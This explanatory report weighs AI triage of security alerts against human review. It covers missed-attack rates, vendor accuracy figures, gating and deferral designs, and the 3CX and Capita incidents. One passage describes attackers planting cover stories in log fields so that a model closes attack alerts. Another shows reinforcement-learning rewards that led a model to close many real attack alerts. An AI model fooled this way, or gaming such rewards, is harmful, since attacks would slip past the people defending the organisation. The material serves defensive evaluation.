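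The simulated company was also unlike a real one, with about 49 attacks a day and complete logs on every system. Complete logs should make triage easier, so results could be worse in real conditions, but the model also had to judge an unusually varied set of attacks designed to resemble legitimate work. Eight of the 49 alerts that Canale scored as false involved attacks that had begun before he started counting, so not all of the 90% were harmless. The simulation is good evidence that a model can remove most false alerts while also removing many attacks, but weak evidence of how many attacks a real SOC would miss.

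### Attacks that were missing from the training data

A SOC could instead train a model on its own past alerts. Canale tested this approach by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on simulated alerts with known answers, leaving out some types of attack. After one pass through the training data, the model closed 11% of alerts for attack types included in training and 36% of alerts for the types left out. After a second pass, these rates fell to 2% and 13%, and the model still closed 89% of false alerts.

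He then continued the training with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a numerical reward for each. In six runs that started from the one-pass model, the share of unfamiliar attack alerts the model closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%, and the share of familiar ones rose too.

The rewards offer a possible explanation. In most of the runs, the model earned 1 point for closing a false alert and nothing for sending it to review. It lost 1 point for closing an attack alert and earned 0.5 for sending one to review. If an alert has a probability *p* of belonging to an attack, closing it earns on average

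(1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*,

and sending it to review earns 0.5*p*. Closing pays better whenever 1 − 2*p* > 0.5*p*, or *p* < 0.4. So the model did best by closing alerts that had a 39% chance of being attacks. In the earlier example of a $10 review and a $50,000 loss, the threshold was 0.02%.

Canale treats this as a hypothesis. In two of the six runs, he made the penalty for closing an attack five times larger. Wrong closures of unfamiliar attacks fell in one of those runs and rose slightly in the other. When the training data covered every type of attack, a single run of reinforcement learning reduced wrong closures from 27% to 16%. The unfamiliar attacks were also a narrow group, because 56 of the 83 alerts involved employees using emergency access when there was no emergency.

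If a SOC tests its software on old cases that include only the kinds of attack the model was trained on, the measured false-negative rate will probably be too low, because the test leaves out the unfamiliar attacks that the model is more likely to miss.

### What vendors' percentages measure

Rapid7 describes its 99.93% figure, which looks far better than any result in these two studies, in several ways. Its product announcement uses "benign alert accuracy" in the headline and "benign alert closure rate" in the text. Rapid7's *Helping us help you* (2025) says only that the triage "operates with 99.93% accuracy". Neither source gives a formula, a test set or a rate of missed attacks.

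If the figure is the share of benign alerts that the software closes, it does not measure how the software handles attacks, and software that closed every alert would score 100%. If the figure is the share of all verdicts that were correct, software that closed every alert would still score 99.9% in a SOC where one alert in 1,000 belonged to an attack.

The figure could also be a negative predictive value, which would fit Rapid7's claim in a press release that its triage "closes benign alerts with 99.93% accuracy". But the systems in the two studies would have done about as well by that measure if only one alert in 1,000 belonged to an attack and each system closed the same shares of attack and benign alerts as in its test.

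| System | Attack alerts closed | Negative predictive value at one attack alert in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 without search tools | 36% | 99.96% |
| Direct-Prompt | 40% | 99.96% |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 53% | 99.94% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 70% | 99.92% |

The 99.93% would therefore be compatible with software that closes more than half of all attack alerts, and also with software that closes almost none. Suppose a program closes 90% of benign alerts and 99.93% of its closures are correct. If one alert in 1,000 belongs to an attack, the program closes 63% of attack alerts. If 7.5% do, the share that Kaspersky linked to real incidents in 2023, it closes only 0.8% of them. A customer cannot tell these cases apart without knowing how common attacks were among the alerts.

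It is also unclear how many alerts the figure covers. The announcement mentions it alongside "more than 8 trillion weekly alerts", which would be about 13 million a second. If 0.07% of those were errors, the software would make more than five billion mistakes a week. The trillions probably refer to raw log events, very few of which would become alerts for an analyst. An earlier version of the announcement from Rapid7 (2025) gave nearly 5 trillion a week and the same percentage.

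None of this means that Rapid7's software misses many attacks. The company shows customers which information led to each automatic closure, and warns that relying on automation without understanding how it reaches decisions can lead to missed threats. The published percentage can't replace checking individual closures, but customers could use these records to check some of them.

CrowdStrike (2025), another American security company, defines its figure more clearly. Its triage system, Charlotte AI, agreed with the company's own analysts more than 98% of the time. A CrowdStrike datasheet restates this as "+98% accuracy", which is a stronger claim, because the software and the analysts can agree and both be wrong about an attack. Even if the analysts were always right, software that closed all 20 attack alerts in a set of 1,000 could still agree with them on 98% of the alerts. Radiant Security,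 which sells a similar product, advertises 97% accuracy, defined as how often the system's verdict is right. Like the other figures, this one combines many easy benign alerts with a few attacks.

A test that reports missed attacks separately can also mislead if it is very small. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) tested a triage agent on six artificial alerts and reported that the agent caught every attack without a false alarm. The results imply that only four of the six alerts were attacks. An agent that misses 40% of attack alerts would catch all four about one time in eight.

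Sophos's estimate for AACT is more useful because it rests on analysts' review of sampled alerts. AACT's false-negative rate of 1.36% is far below the 40% to 70% in ALERT-BENCH, but the systems did different jobs. AACT had learned from Sophos's own alerts, while the ALERT-BENCH agents had no training on the organisation's past cases. Sophos's estimate also did not count an attack as an error if its analysts would have dismissed it too.

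## Which alerts must go to a person

In most of the tests described so far, software could close any alert it classified as harmless. A SOC can restrict this in three ways. It can set a policy gate, which is a fixed rule outside the model that limits which alerts the model may close. It can require stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It can also use learned deferral, in which a second model is trained to send a person the alerts that the first is likely to get wrong.

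### A policy gate on risk and confidence

The simplest policy gates apply to a particular asset or type of alert, for example by barring the model from closing any alert about the payroll server. The gate that Canale tested in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* uses the detection stage's risk score and the model's stated confidence. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, as do some rare and severe signals. The model judges the rest, but it may close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

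The risk score gives less weight to frequent signals, as described earlier. If a detection rule with score *s* fires *f* times a day across the company, each of its signals has the weight

*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10),

and raises the existing risk *r* to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

For example, two signals with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 give a risk of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The risk halves every six hours, and part of each signal's weight passes to linked people and machines.

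Over three simulated periods, this detection stage found 127 of 209 attacks. Of those, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's decision, and the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 and cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. With so few cases, a model that dismissed 11% of such attacks would still have a one-in-20 chance of dismissing none. The three later periods, in which it dismissed four, were a fairer test because Canale generated them after finalizing the design.

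The gate contributed modestly to the good result. Without it, Gemini 4 would have lost four attacks in the first three periods, and analysts would have had 2.5 fewer false alerts a day. The detection stage made a larger difference. In one period, Gemini 4 kept 67% of all attacks in the queue behind the full detection stage and 37% behind a simpler one, with the same number of false alerts.

The gate's confidence rule is also fragile. Canale tried small models he had trained himself, and they output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer because every training example contained that number. The rule therefore never stopped them from closing an alert, and one of the models missed 15 of the 25 attacks. The risk rule still worked because it does not depend on the model's output.

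Neither rule helps when an attack raises no alert. Canale wrote ten of his 26 attack types after tuning the detection rules. The pipeline found only 14 of the 81 attacks of those types (17%), compared with 113 of the 128 others (88%). The detection stage found the same 127 attacks, so every missed attack escaped before reaching the model or the gate.

### More evidence for closing than for escalating

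AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), the sixth design in the ALERT-BENCH study, relies on its stricter standard for closing alerts rather than a fixed list of alerts that must go to a person. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes how AIDA divides the work among three language-model agents and one ordinary program.

An agent called the Strategist decides what to search for. A program called the Executor runs each search and writes the result to a ledger that the agents can add to but not alter. The ledger distinguishes a search that found nothing from a search that failed. After at most five searches, the Strategist must propose a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it.

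The Adversary then receives the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can point to evidence that contradicts the proposal or name missing evidence that might change it. The Judge then weighs the proposal and the challenge against the ledger. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate the alert, and either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently complete investigation to close it. If something important is missing, the Judge can order another round of searches, up to three rounds in total.

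One alert reported a successful email login by the user rebecca.blake from an address inside the company. The Strategist found seven such logins in three minutes and proposed, with a confidence of 0.95, that this was an attack. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins and no logins from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same pattern. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

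On the same 1,247 alerts as the other designs, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, a false-negative rate of 3.1%, compared with 40.4% for the best of the others. It would have sent analysts about 230 alerts (18.4%), of which only about 12 were harmless. AIDA ran an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

The low miss rate seems to come mainly from how the Strategist investigates, not from the independent challenge. Its instructions include not treating an empty search as proof that an alert is harmless. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to close a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated, so it never caught an attack alert that the Strategist had missed. Tsegai and colleagues also ran the Strategist alone on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack. It missed four, as many as the full system, while processing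 less than a fifth as much text. The challenge and the Judge did reduce false alarms, from five to one.

With GPT-4.1, the Judge never ordered a second round, so the study hardly tested what happens when the Judge considers the evidence incomplete. The researchers had also refined the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario, in which two detection rules produced nearly all the attack alerts. Results from a second scenario, with different attacks and far fewer attack alerts, are somewhat reassuring. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts there and raised only two false alarms among 317 harmless alerts.

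### Learning when to hand over

A policy gate and AIDA both ask how dangerous or how well understood an alert is. Learned deferral also asks whether a person would do any better. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that divide decisions between people and machines, defines the aim as minimising the total cost of errors, counting the machine's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it hands over. If *L*ₘ(*x*) is the expected cost of letting the software decide alert *x*, *L*ₕ(*x*) the expected cost of an analyst's errors on it and *R* the cost of the review, the software should hand over the alert when

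*L*ₕ(*x*) + *R* < *L*ₘ(*x*).

An alert that confuses the software and analysts equally is then not worth handing over.

*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to security alerts. In its system, L2DHF, four classifiers first vote on how severe an alert is, from "normal" to "critical". If the alert matches one that an analyst has already judged, it gets the analyst's label. Otherwise another model, which learns by trial and error, either accepts the classifiers' label or defers the alert to an analyst.

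The second model earns points according to what the analyst finds. It loses 5 points if the classifiers were right and the review was unnecessary. If they were wrong, it gains between 1 point for a normal alert and 9 for a critical one. Accepting a label always scores 0, even when the label hides a critical alert. Suppose there is a probability *p* that an alert is critical and mislabelled, and that the label is otherwise right. Deferring it then earns on average

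9*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 5,

which is positive only if *p* is above 5/14, or about 36%, compared with the threshold of 0.02% in the earlier cost example. A SOC can change the points, and it would have to change them drastically before using such a model to close alerts.

The researchers simulated 12 weeks of work on two public datasets of network traffic, with about 400 alerts an hour. A single simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, which took from 1 minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, L2DHF correctly labeled 97.7% of the critical alerts it processed, compared with 84.1% for the classifiers alone and 86.4% for a fixed rule that deferred an alert to the analyst when fewer than three classifiers agreed.

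On the other dataset, CICIDS2017, L2DHF scored 100% on the 348 of 553 critical alerts it processed before the analyst's time ran out. The other 205 kept the classifiers' label, which was right about 62% of the time. Overall, about 86% of critical alerts got the right label, compared with about 60% under the fixed rule. These totals assume that "accuracy" means the share of truly critical alerts with the right label. The counts support that reading, though the paper's formula is ambiguous and Ndichu and colleagues also flag the definition of the measure.

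The simulated analyst copied the correct answers from the dataset, so it never made a mistake. Real reviewers do make mistakes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) criticises most work on learned deferral for assuming that a person's reliability stays constant despite fatigue, and proposes basing each decision to defer on the reviewer's recent results. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier research often ignored that some errors are more serious than others and that people can review only so much, both of which matter to a SOC.

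Another difficulty is that the software usually receives corrections only for alerts that a person reviewed. If it confidently closes one kind of attack alert, it will get no corrections for that kind. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes this limit in its formulation of the problem, along with a penalty for sending alerts to reviewers that depends on how busy they are.

L2DHF adds to this problem by leaving some alerts out of the deferral step. On UNSW-NB15, the researchers excluded normal alerts because the classifiers had labelled all of them correctly, and they suggest doing the same on CICIDS2017 to save the analyst's time. In a live SOC, the software could exclude only the alerts it had labelled normal itself, including every attack it was about to close.

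### Alerts that the logs cannot settle

If an attack and a harmless event leave identical records, neither a program nor an analyst can tell them apart from those records alone, however long they spend. AIDA missed all three attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH whose records were identical to those of a harmless event. But an analyst can find a fact that is not in the records, for example by asking the employee whether they made the change.

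The clearest case for sending an alert to a person is when logs are missing. When Canale removed the logs of what programs did on the company's servers, one detection method found 28% of attacks instead of 72%. When he withheld the tables that link people to their devices and roles, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite kept 21% of attacks in the analysts' queue instead of 30%. A policy gate can partly address this by listing the log sources that must be available before the model may close a given type of alert. If a search of those sources failed, the alert would go to a person.

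Alerts about legitimate administration tools are harder to judge, because even complete logs may fit both a harmless and a malicious explanation. Engineers use debuggers, remote sessions and bulk copies every day, and intruders use them too. Canale's simulation included many harmless activities that resembled attacks, such as backups and routine maintenance. Gemini 4 closed mostly the easier false alerts, so the share caused by these activities rose from about half before triage to 2.7 of the 3.3 a day that remained afterwards.

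An attacker can also supply the innocent explanation. Canale had a program write text into fields an attacker would control, such as a command line or the stated reason for an action, and try again if the model did not close the alert. Without this text, Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks. Of the rest, it closed 56% within eight attempts, or 30% when the gate was in place. The texts that worked were cover stories, not instructions to the model. One described a debugger as "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix" (SRE is site reliability engineering, the team that keeps services running). An analyst could ask that team whether it had authorised the debugger.

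Insiders with valid access pose the same difficulty. Some companies let engineers use emergency privileges without prior approval, and an employee who abuses them leaves the same login record as one fixing a real failure. The two cases differ in whether there was an emergency. In the rebecca.blake case, someone else using her password on a computer inside the company could also have produced seven successful logins and no failures. The Judge's verdict was correct and reasonable, but the evidence did not rule out that possibility.

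First-time behaviour can be a sign of an attack, but it is also constant in ordinary use. Canale ran his detection methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American research centre, during which a team of testers had imitated attackers. The methods flagged 32,000 events a day as new, mostly a user's first login to a particular machine. With a limit of 100 false alerts a day, the methods detected the testers' activity only once. New software causes the same problem. In the simulation, detection of attacks that used a new malicious program fell from 70% to 5% when employees installed 300 new harmless programs a day.

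All these cases offer at least one trusted fact to check against, such as an approved change or a known program. Attackers who compromise trusted software remove that check as well.

### The 3CX compromise

3CX, which makes an app for phone calls over the internet, had more than 600,000 customers in March 2023, according to *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023). Attackers had inserted malicious code into the desktop version, which reached customers as a normal update. SentinelOne, a security company, found that the malicious files were signed with a compromised code-signing certificate, so they appeared to come from a legitimate developer. The code collected passwords stored in browsers and information about the computer, according to *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, a notice from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre.

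SentinelOne's software detected the 3CX app by its behaviour and blocked it. Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* recounts that SentinelOne was seeing a spike in detections by 22 March, and that customers began discussing online that day alerts they thought were false alarms.

Nick Galea, the chief executive of 3CX, said in an interview for CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that antivirus products often flagged internet phone apps, so "we didn't take it that seriously". The company uploaded the app to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus engines. None of them flagged it, and 3CX did not investigate further at the time. In an email quoted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), Galea said that the company repeated the check a few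 days later and got the same result. 3CX recognised how serious the problem was only on 29 March, when the security company CrowdStrike reported an attack by hackers linked to North Korea.

The people who made this mistake worked for 3CX, the app's maker, not for a SOC defending its own network, and no triage software was involved. But a triage program could easily reason in the same way, that earlier alerts about such apps were false, the file has a valid signature, and a scan found nothing. The VirusTotal result showed only that the other engines did not recognise the file. Like an empty log search, it was weak evidence of safety, and repeating the scan added little.

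The belief that phone apps cause false alarms was also partly right. Fortinet, another security company, found that installing the 3CX app set off one of Fortinet's detections because the app opens a network port as part of its normal operation. A SOC could therefore have received both a real alert and a false alarm about the same program.

Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* describes how the company's product blocked the 3CX update while customers complained that their call centres could not work. Even the company's specialists took almost a day to find out why the product had blocked the update, and some customers overrode the block in the meantime. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but it suggests that reviewers would often have reached the wrong verdict in a short review.

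### The 3CX alert under each method

Suppose a company's security software flagged the 3CX app on one laptop on 22 March, and the company used each of these methods to decide what to do.

The result under Canale's gate depends on how many other laptops have the app. Suppose the detection has a score of 0.9 and fires once that day, giving it a weight of 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82. The risk is below 0.9, so the model could close the alert if its confidence were high enough. If the laptop also contacted an unfamiliar server, a signal with a weight of 0.5, the risk would rise to 1 − 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.91, and the alert would go to an analyst regardless of the model's output.

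Now suppose that 100 laptops install the update on the same day and each sets off both signals. The two weights fall to 0.08 and 0.05, and the risk for each laptop is only 0.13. Canale's detection stage needs a risk of 0.7 to raise an alert, so leaving aside the links between machines, no laptop would raise one. Discounting common signals works well against noisy rules, but it also lowers the risk score for a compromised update installed on many machines. The company would need a separate rule for this case, such as one that sends any malware detection on widely installed software to a person.

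With AIDA, the Strategist might propose closing the alert because of the valid signature and the clean scan. The Adversary could then ask what the program did after it started. According to Elastic, a security software company, the malware contacted the attackers' server and then downloaded another program, so network logs might reveal the attack. But if the security software had blocked the app in time, there would be no such traffic. The Judge would have to decide whether a signature and a clean scan count as positive evidence that the activity was harmless. If it decided they did, it would repeat 3CX's mistake. AIDA also does not automatically escalate an alert that is still unresolved after three rounds. The Judge must choose a verdict from the evidence it has, so a SOC would have to add its own rule to send such alerts to a person.

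Learned deferral would probably do worst here. If earlier alerts about phone apps had all been false, the classifiers would tend to label this one normal too, and a rule that defers alerts when classifiers disagree would not send it to an analyst. L2DHF might not reach that step, because it reuses the analyst's label when a new alert matches one already judged. A model that learns from past corrections has few relevant ones to learn from the first time an attack looks like a familiar false alarm.

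If any of the three methods sent the alert to a person, that person would need time and evidence other than another antivirus scan. Otherwise, they would probably reach the same conclusion as 3CX.

### Whether broad gates bring back the overload

A SOC that sends every ambiguous alert to a person could soon have as many alerts to review as before. In ALERT-BENCH, one detection rule, which reports encrypted connections, produced 273 harmless alerts and 3 attack alerts. If nothing else separated them, roughly 1% of these alerts would belong to an attack, which is about 50 times the 0.02% threshold, so analysts would have to read all 276. That is 22% of the sample, more than AIDA's entire investigation load.

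A narrow gate can be much cheaper. Canale's gate added 2.5 false alerts a day and kept four attacks in the queue over four and a half simulated days, so analysts read about three extra false alerts for each attack kept. But his simulated company had more than 40 attacks a day. If attacks were a thousand times rarer, or about one every three weeks, the same gate would require roughly 2,800 extra reviews per attack kept. At $10 a review, that would cost $28,000, which is still less than the assumed loss of $50,000. At $50 a review, it would cost $140,000, which is more than the loss. Both figures could be well off because the estimate is based on only four attacks, but the cost of a review clearly matters as much as the design of the gate.

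Overload can also remove this protection without anyone deciding to remove it. In the L2DHF simulation on CICIDS2017, 90% of alerts reached the deferral step when the analyst had no time left, so those alerts kept the classifiers' label. A SOC that automatically closes alerts labelled normal would then dismiss alerts that the second model had never assessed. It is safer to leave such alerts open and mark them as undecided, so that the backlog shows how many more alerts the gate sends than the team can review.

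Reviewing related alerts together would reduce the load further. Because Canale's detection stage spreads risk across linked people and machines, analysts had to open an average of 4.3 case files per attack it found, compared with 1.2 under ordinary tuned rules. He suggests merging linked alerts into a single incident but did not test this. If a hundred laptops each produced an alert about the 3CX update, analysts would need to investigate the app thoroughly once, then check which laptops had run it.

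## Human decisions on critical escalations

Escalating an alert protects an organisation only if someone acts on it before the attacker does serious damage. The analyst has to check whether the attack is real, weigh the harm of acting against the harm of waiting, choose how to contain the attack, and record the decision.

### From alert to containment

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises responders to verify that an incident has occurred, then estimate how severe and urgent it is. It also recommends that a SOC prioritize incidents by factors such as the importance of the machine, how far the attack has progressed and how hard recovery would be, rather than handle them in order of arrival.

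Analysts can confirm an attack without a full investigation, once they have enough evidence to justify the next step. The quickest check is often to ask the employee whose account or laptop is involved. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) notes that security teams need the authority to ask such questions. A phone call is safer than an email, because an attacker who controls the account could answer the email.

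The analyst can then contain the attack by stopping one program, blocking an internet address, isolating a machine from the network, suspending an account or shutting down a whole service. The right choice depends on how far the attacker has got. If a malicious program has already downloaded another, stopping the first is not enough. Isolating a laptop won't contain an attacker who has stolen an administrator's password and moved to a server. Responders sometimes leave an attacker active for a while to learn more about the attack, which NIST treats as a trade-off against a quick return to normal work.

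The record should state who decided, when and on what evidence, and what happened next. It should also include anything the software did by itself, since people may later disagree about whether it acted.

### The cost of isolating the wrong machine

Isolating a machine that runs a company's payments stops the payments, whether or not there was an attack. Even correct containment can be hard to sustain, as when customers overrode the block on the 3CX update.

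A simple calculation shows when to isolate a machine without waiting for a reviewer. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *D* the cost of the disruption and *L* the extra loss if a real attack continues until the reviewer answers. Isolating the machine now costs *D* in either case. Waiting costs nothing if the alert is harmless, but if the attack is real it costs *L*, plus *D* when the reviewer isolates the machine later. Isolating now is therefore cheaper when *D* < *p*(*L* + *D*), or

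*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

Suppose leaving an attack alone overnight would cost $50,000 more than stopping it. If isolating a laptop over a false alarm costs $200 in lost work, the SOC should isolate it whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.4%. If isolating a payment server over a false alarm costs $100,000, the probability has to be above 67%. An alert with a 10% chance of being real would justify isolating the laptop but not the server. For the server, the analyst should look for a cheaper step, such as blocking its connections to one unfamiliar address. If that costs $1,000 in a false alarm and stops a real attack equally well, it is worthwhile when the probability is above about 2%.

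The threshold also depends on the expected wait. If an analyst will answer within ten minutes and the attacker can do only $500 of damage in that time, the threshold for isolating the laptop rises from 0.4% to 29%. It therefore makes sense to wait for the analyst during a well-staffed day and to isolate the laptop automatically at night.

### Automatic containment in a simulation

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale compared human and automatic containment on the simulated attacks described earlier, 39 of which had raised an alert. In one version, a person reviewed every alert after a delay drawn from a distribution based on working hours. In the other, a language model judged each alert first. If the model called an alert malicious with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, the system immediately isolated the person, device or service involved. The system closed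 alerts the model called benign and sent the rest to a person.

| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Reviews per day | Isolations per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 | – |
| Automatic containment | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 | 16, of which 2 hit benign activity |

Automatic containment was faster and left analysts with far less work, but it contained 15 fewer attacks. Canale concludes that the added speed came with wrongful isolations and with attacks missed because the model closed their alerts.

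Most of the saved work came from closing alerts, while the speed came from isolating machines. If each isolation came from one alert, the model isolated machines in response to 16 of the 76 alerts a day, passed on 6 and closed about 54. A SOC could let software isolate machines without letting it close alerts. People would then have about 60 alerts a day to review, plus a check on each isolation, and no attack would be dismissed because the model had classified it as benign. None of Canale's policies included this combination.

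At 45 minutes each, the median in Prophet's survey, 76 reviews a day would take 57 hours. That would require about seven analysts working eight-hour shifts, many more than most SOCs have.

The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so the difference of about 20 minutes is not the time saved on any particular attack. The 28.7-minute figure also depends on Canale's assumption about how quickly people respond. His description of the simulation covers reviewers' delays but not their mistakes, and real reviewers would probably have missed some of the 32 attacks.

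A stricter policy requiring a confidence of 0.95 reduced isolations to 14 a day and wrongful ones to 1.3 a day. That improvement is too small to rely on, because over the day and a half that counted, it amounts to two wrongful isolations instead of three.

The simulated company faces unusually many attacks, which also makes automatic isolation look more accurate than it would be elsewhere. If attacks were a thousand times rarer and harmless lookalikes just as common, the system would isolate about 140 harmless people, devices or services for each real attack it acted on, so about 0.7% of isolations would involve a real attack. Under the costs assumed above, that rate would still be high enough to justify isolating a laptop but far too low for a payment server. One of the harmless cases Canale mentions is an engineer isolated while dealing with an incident, which could prolong an outage.

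### Capita's 58 hours

Capita is a British outsourcing company that administers pensions, among other services. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined it £14 million over a 2023 attack in which intruders stole data about more than 6.6 million people. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives this timeline.

| Date and time | Event | Time since the alert |
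|---|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's device downloads a malicious file | – |
| 22 March, 08:00 | Security software raises a high-priority alert | 0 |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | The SOC receives a warning about a missed response deadline | 50 minutes |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The attacker logs in with a domain administrator account | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC quarantines the device | 58 hours 7 minutes |
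| 29 March, 17:26 | The attacker starts copying data out | over 7 days |
| 31 March, 00:22 | The attacker starts deploying ransomware | over 8 days |

A domain administrator account controls the machines and accounts across a company's network. By the time the SOC quarantined the first device, the attacker had held such an account for more than two days and no longer needed the device. Capita released the device from quarantine on 28 March, after an antivirus scan found nothing. The SOC's written procedure included an instruction to find out how far an attack had spread, but the ICO could not establish whether anyone had.

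Nobody acted on the alert, although it identified the device, carried the second-highest priority and pointed to a procedure for analysts to follow. Software had not wrongly closed it. Capita often had only one analyst per shift, whereas the ICO considers three typical for a company of its size. The SOC aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but it never managed more than 29% in any month from November 2022 to March 2023.

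Capita said its SOC had been dealing with far more alerts than usual, and high-priority alerts did run at twice the average of the previous six months in the first three weeks of March. But the SOC had responded even more slowly in December and January, when there were fewer alerts, so the ICO concluded that the problem was long-standing. Capita also objected that the one-hour target was an internal ambition, not a legal duty. The ICO found the target reasonable after comparing it with the published targets of 16 other monitoring services, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged a little over one hour.

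Capita and the ICO also disagreed about what the security software had done. Capita said the software had stopped the malicious program as soon as it detected it. It said the SOC could not remove the laptop from the network immediately and had raised a ticket to have it removed. The ICO replied that Capita's earlier answers had not mentioned this and that the incident log did not make it clear. The ICO accepts in its public summary, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), that some automated action followed immediately. Either way, the program had run long enough to download two others, QakBot and Cobalt Strike, which gave the attacker control of the device.

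The ICO found that a response within one hour, or even four, would more likely than not have confined the attack to one device. The timeline makes this plausible, but the finding is a judgement about what would have happened, and no tribunal tested it because Capita admitted the failings and agreed not to appeal. The £14 million fine covered weak controls over administrator accounts as well as the delay.

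### Deadlines and fallback rules

When Capita's SOC missed its deadline, a warning went to the same overloaded team that had missed it, and nothing else happened automatically. Four rules would have covered this situation.

A response deadline should be shorter than the time an attacker needs to spread. The ICO cites CrowdStrike's estimate that attackers take an average of 1 hour 58 minutes to move from the first machine to another. A SOC with a four-hour target could meet it every time and still be too late for a typical attack. Since 1 hour 58 minutes is an average, even a one-hour target would be too slow for some attackers. The SOC should also report how often it meets the deadline, because a target missed more than 70% of the time gives little protection.

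When the first analyst does not answer, the alert should go to a named deputy who is not working through the same queue. The deputy needs permission to isolate machines without first asking a manager. NIST recommends that an organisation's policy state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and that everyone involved in the response have the authority they need.

If the deputy does not answer either, software should take a containment step that people can easily reverse. It could cut an ordinary laptop off from everything except the security team's tools, or end an account's open sessions and block new logins until someone has spoken to the owner. Even a reversible step can cause lasting losses. Reconnecting a payment server may take only a minute, but it does not recover the sales lost while the server was offline. The SOC should agree in advance with the owner of each important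 service which steps the software may take.

Irreversible steps should always need a person's approval. Wiping a machine, for example, can destroy the evidence of where the attacker went next. NIST gives shutting down or rebuilding a critical service as an example of a decision that an organisation's leadership may need to make. Those leaders need deputies, or the SOC could lose hours trying to reach them at night.

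If Capita had given the first analyst 20 minutes to respond and the deputy another 20, software would have isolated the laptop at 08:40, three hours and 41 minutes before the attacker used the administrator account. Isolation might still have failed if the attacker had already stolen a password or reached another machine. Capita would also have had to set up automatic isolation beforehand, since its SOC did not have it at the time.

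Automatic isolation needs limits because a faulty detection rule could match every laptop in the company, and an attacker who learned how the system worked could trigger it on purpose to stop the business. A cap on the number of machines that software may isolate in an hour would limit the damage in both cases, with any further isolations referred to the deputy. Someone should also review each isolation soon afterwards, and should not reconnect a machine merely because an antivirus scan found nothing.

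### Official guidance and the case for acting faster

Software that responds to security events automatically is often called SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response. It follows playbooks, which are predefined sets of actions for particular kinds of event. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote its guidance on SOAR with American and other partners, according to *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*, a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

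The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials among the actions that SOAR can automate. It argues that automation can match the speed of attackers who use automated tools, but expects human responders to remain necessary. A badly configured platform may mistake normal behaviour for an attack and disrupt services. The centre therefore calls for security staff to identify which responses to automate, with help from engineers, developers and legal or risk specialists.

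This advice fits the fallback rules but does not set the deadlines. The ICO found that many standards emphasize speed, but none sets exact response times for different kinds of alert. Each SOC has to set its own times, based on what its machines do and how quickly attackers can move between them.

According to the Australian guidance, SOAR is also unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team. Yet an organisation with one analyst per shift is the most likely to leave an urgent alert unanswered. It may be able to solve this by starting with one rule in its existing security software, such as a rule that isolates a laptop when an alert about known malware has gone unanswered. A single rule needs much less configuration than a full platform and puts fewer services at risk.

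Some alerts are too urgent to wait even a short time for a person's decision, so the software should act first and a person should review its decision afterwards. QakBot and Cobalt Strike often appear shortly before ransomware, and the ICO considered that Capita's software should have raised the alert to the highest priority when it identified them. Isolating an employee's laptop immediately would interrupt one person's work for a few hours, while waiting could put the whole network at risk. In an earlier advisory, which the ICO quotes, CISA tells operators of critical infrastructure to isolate affected systems immediately if they detect possible ransomware or state-sponsored activity.

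Isolation is also safer to automate than dismissal because its errors are easier to notice. An employee whose laptop loses its connection will usually call for help, and the SOC can then correct the mistake and adjust the rule. After a wrong dismissal, nobody has a reason to call. Canale recommends automatic action only for a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm. Known malware on an ordinary laptop qualifies, but an unusual login to a payment server does not.

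## What reviewers do when they see the system's verdict

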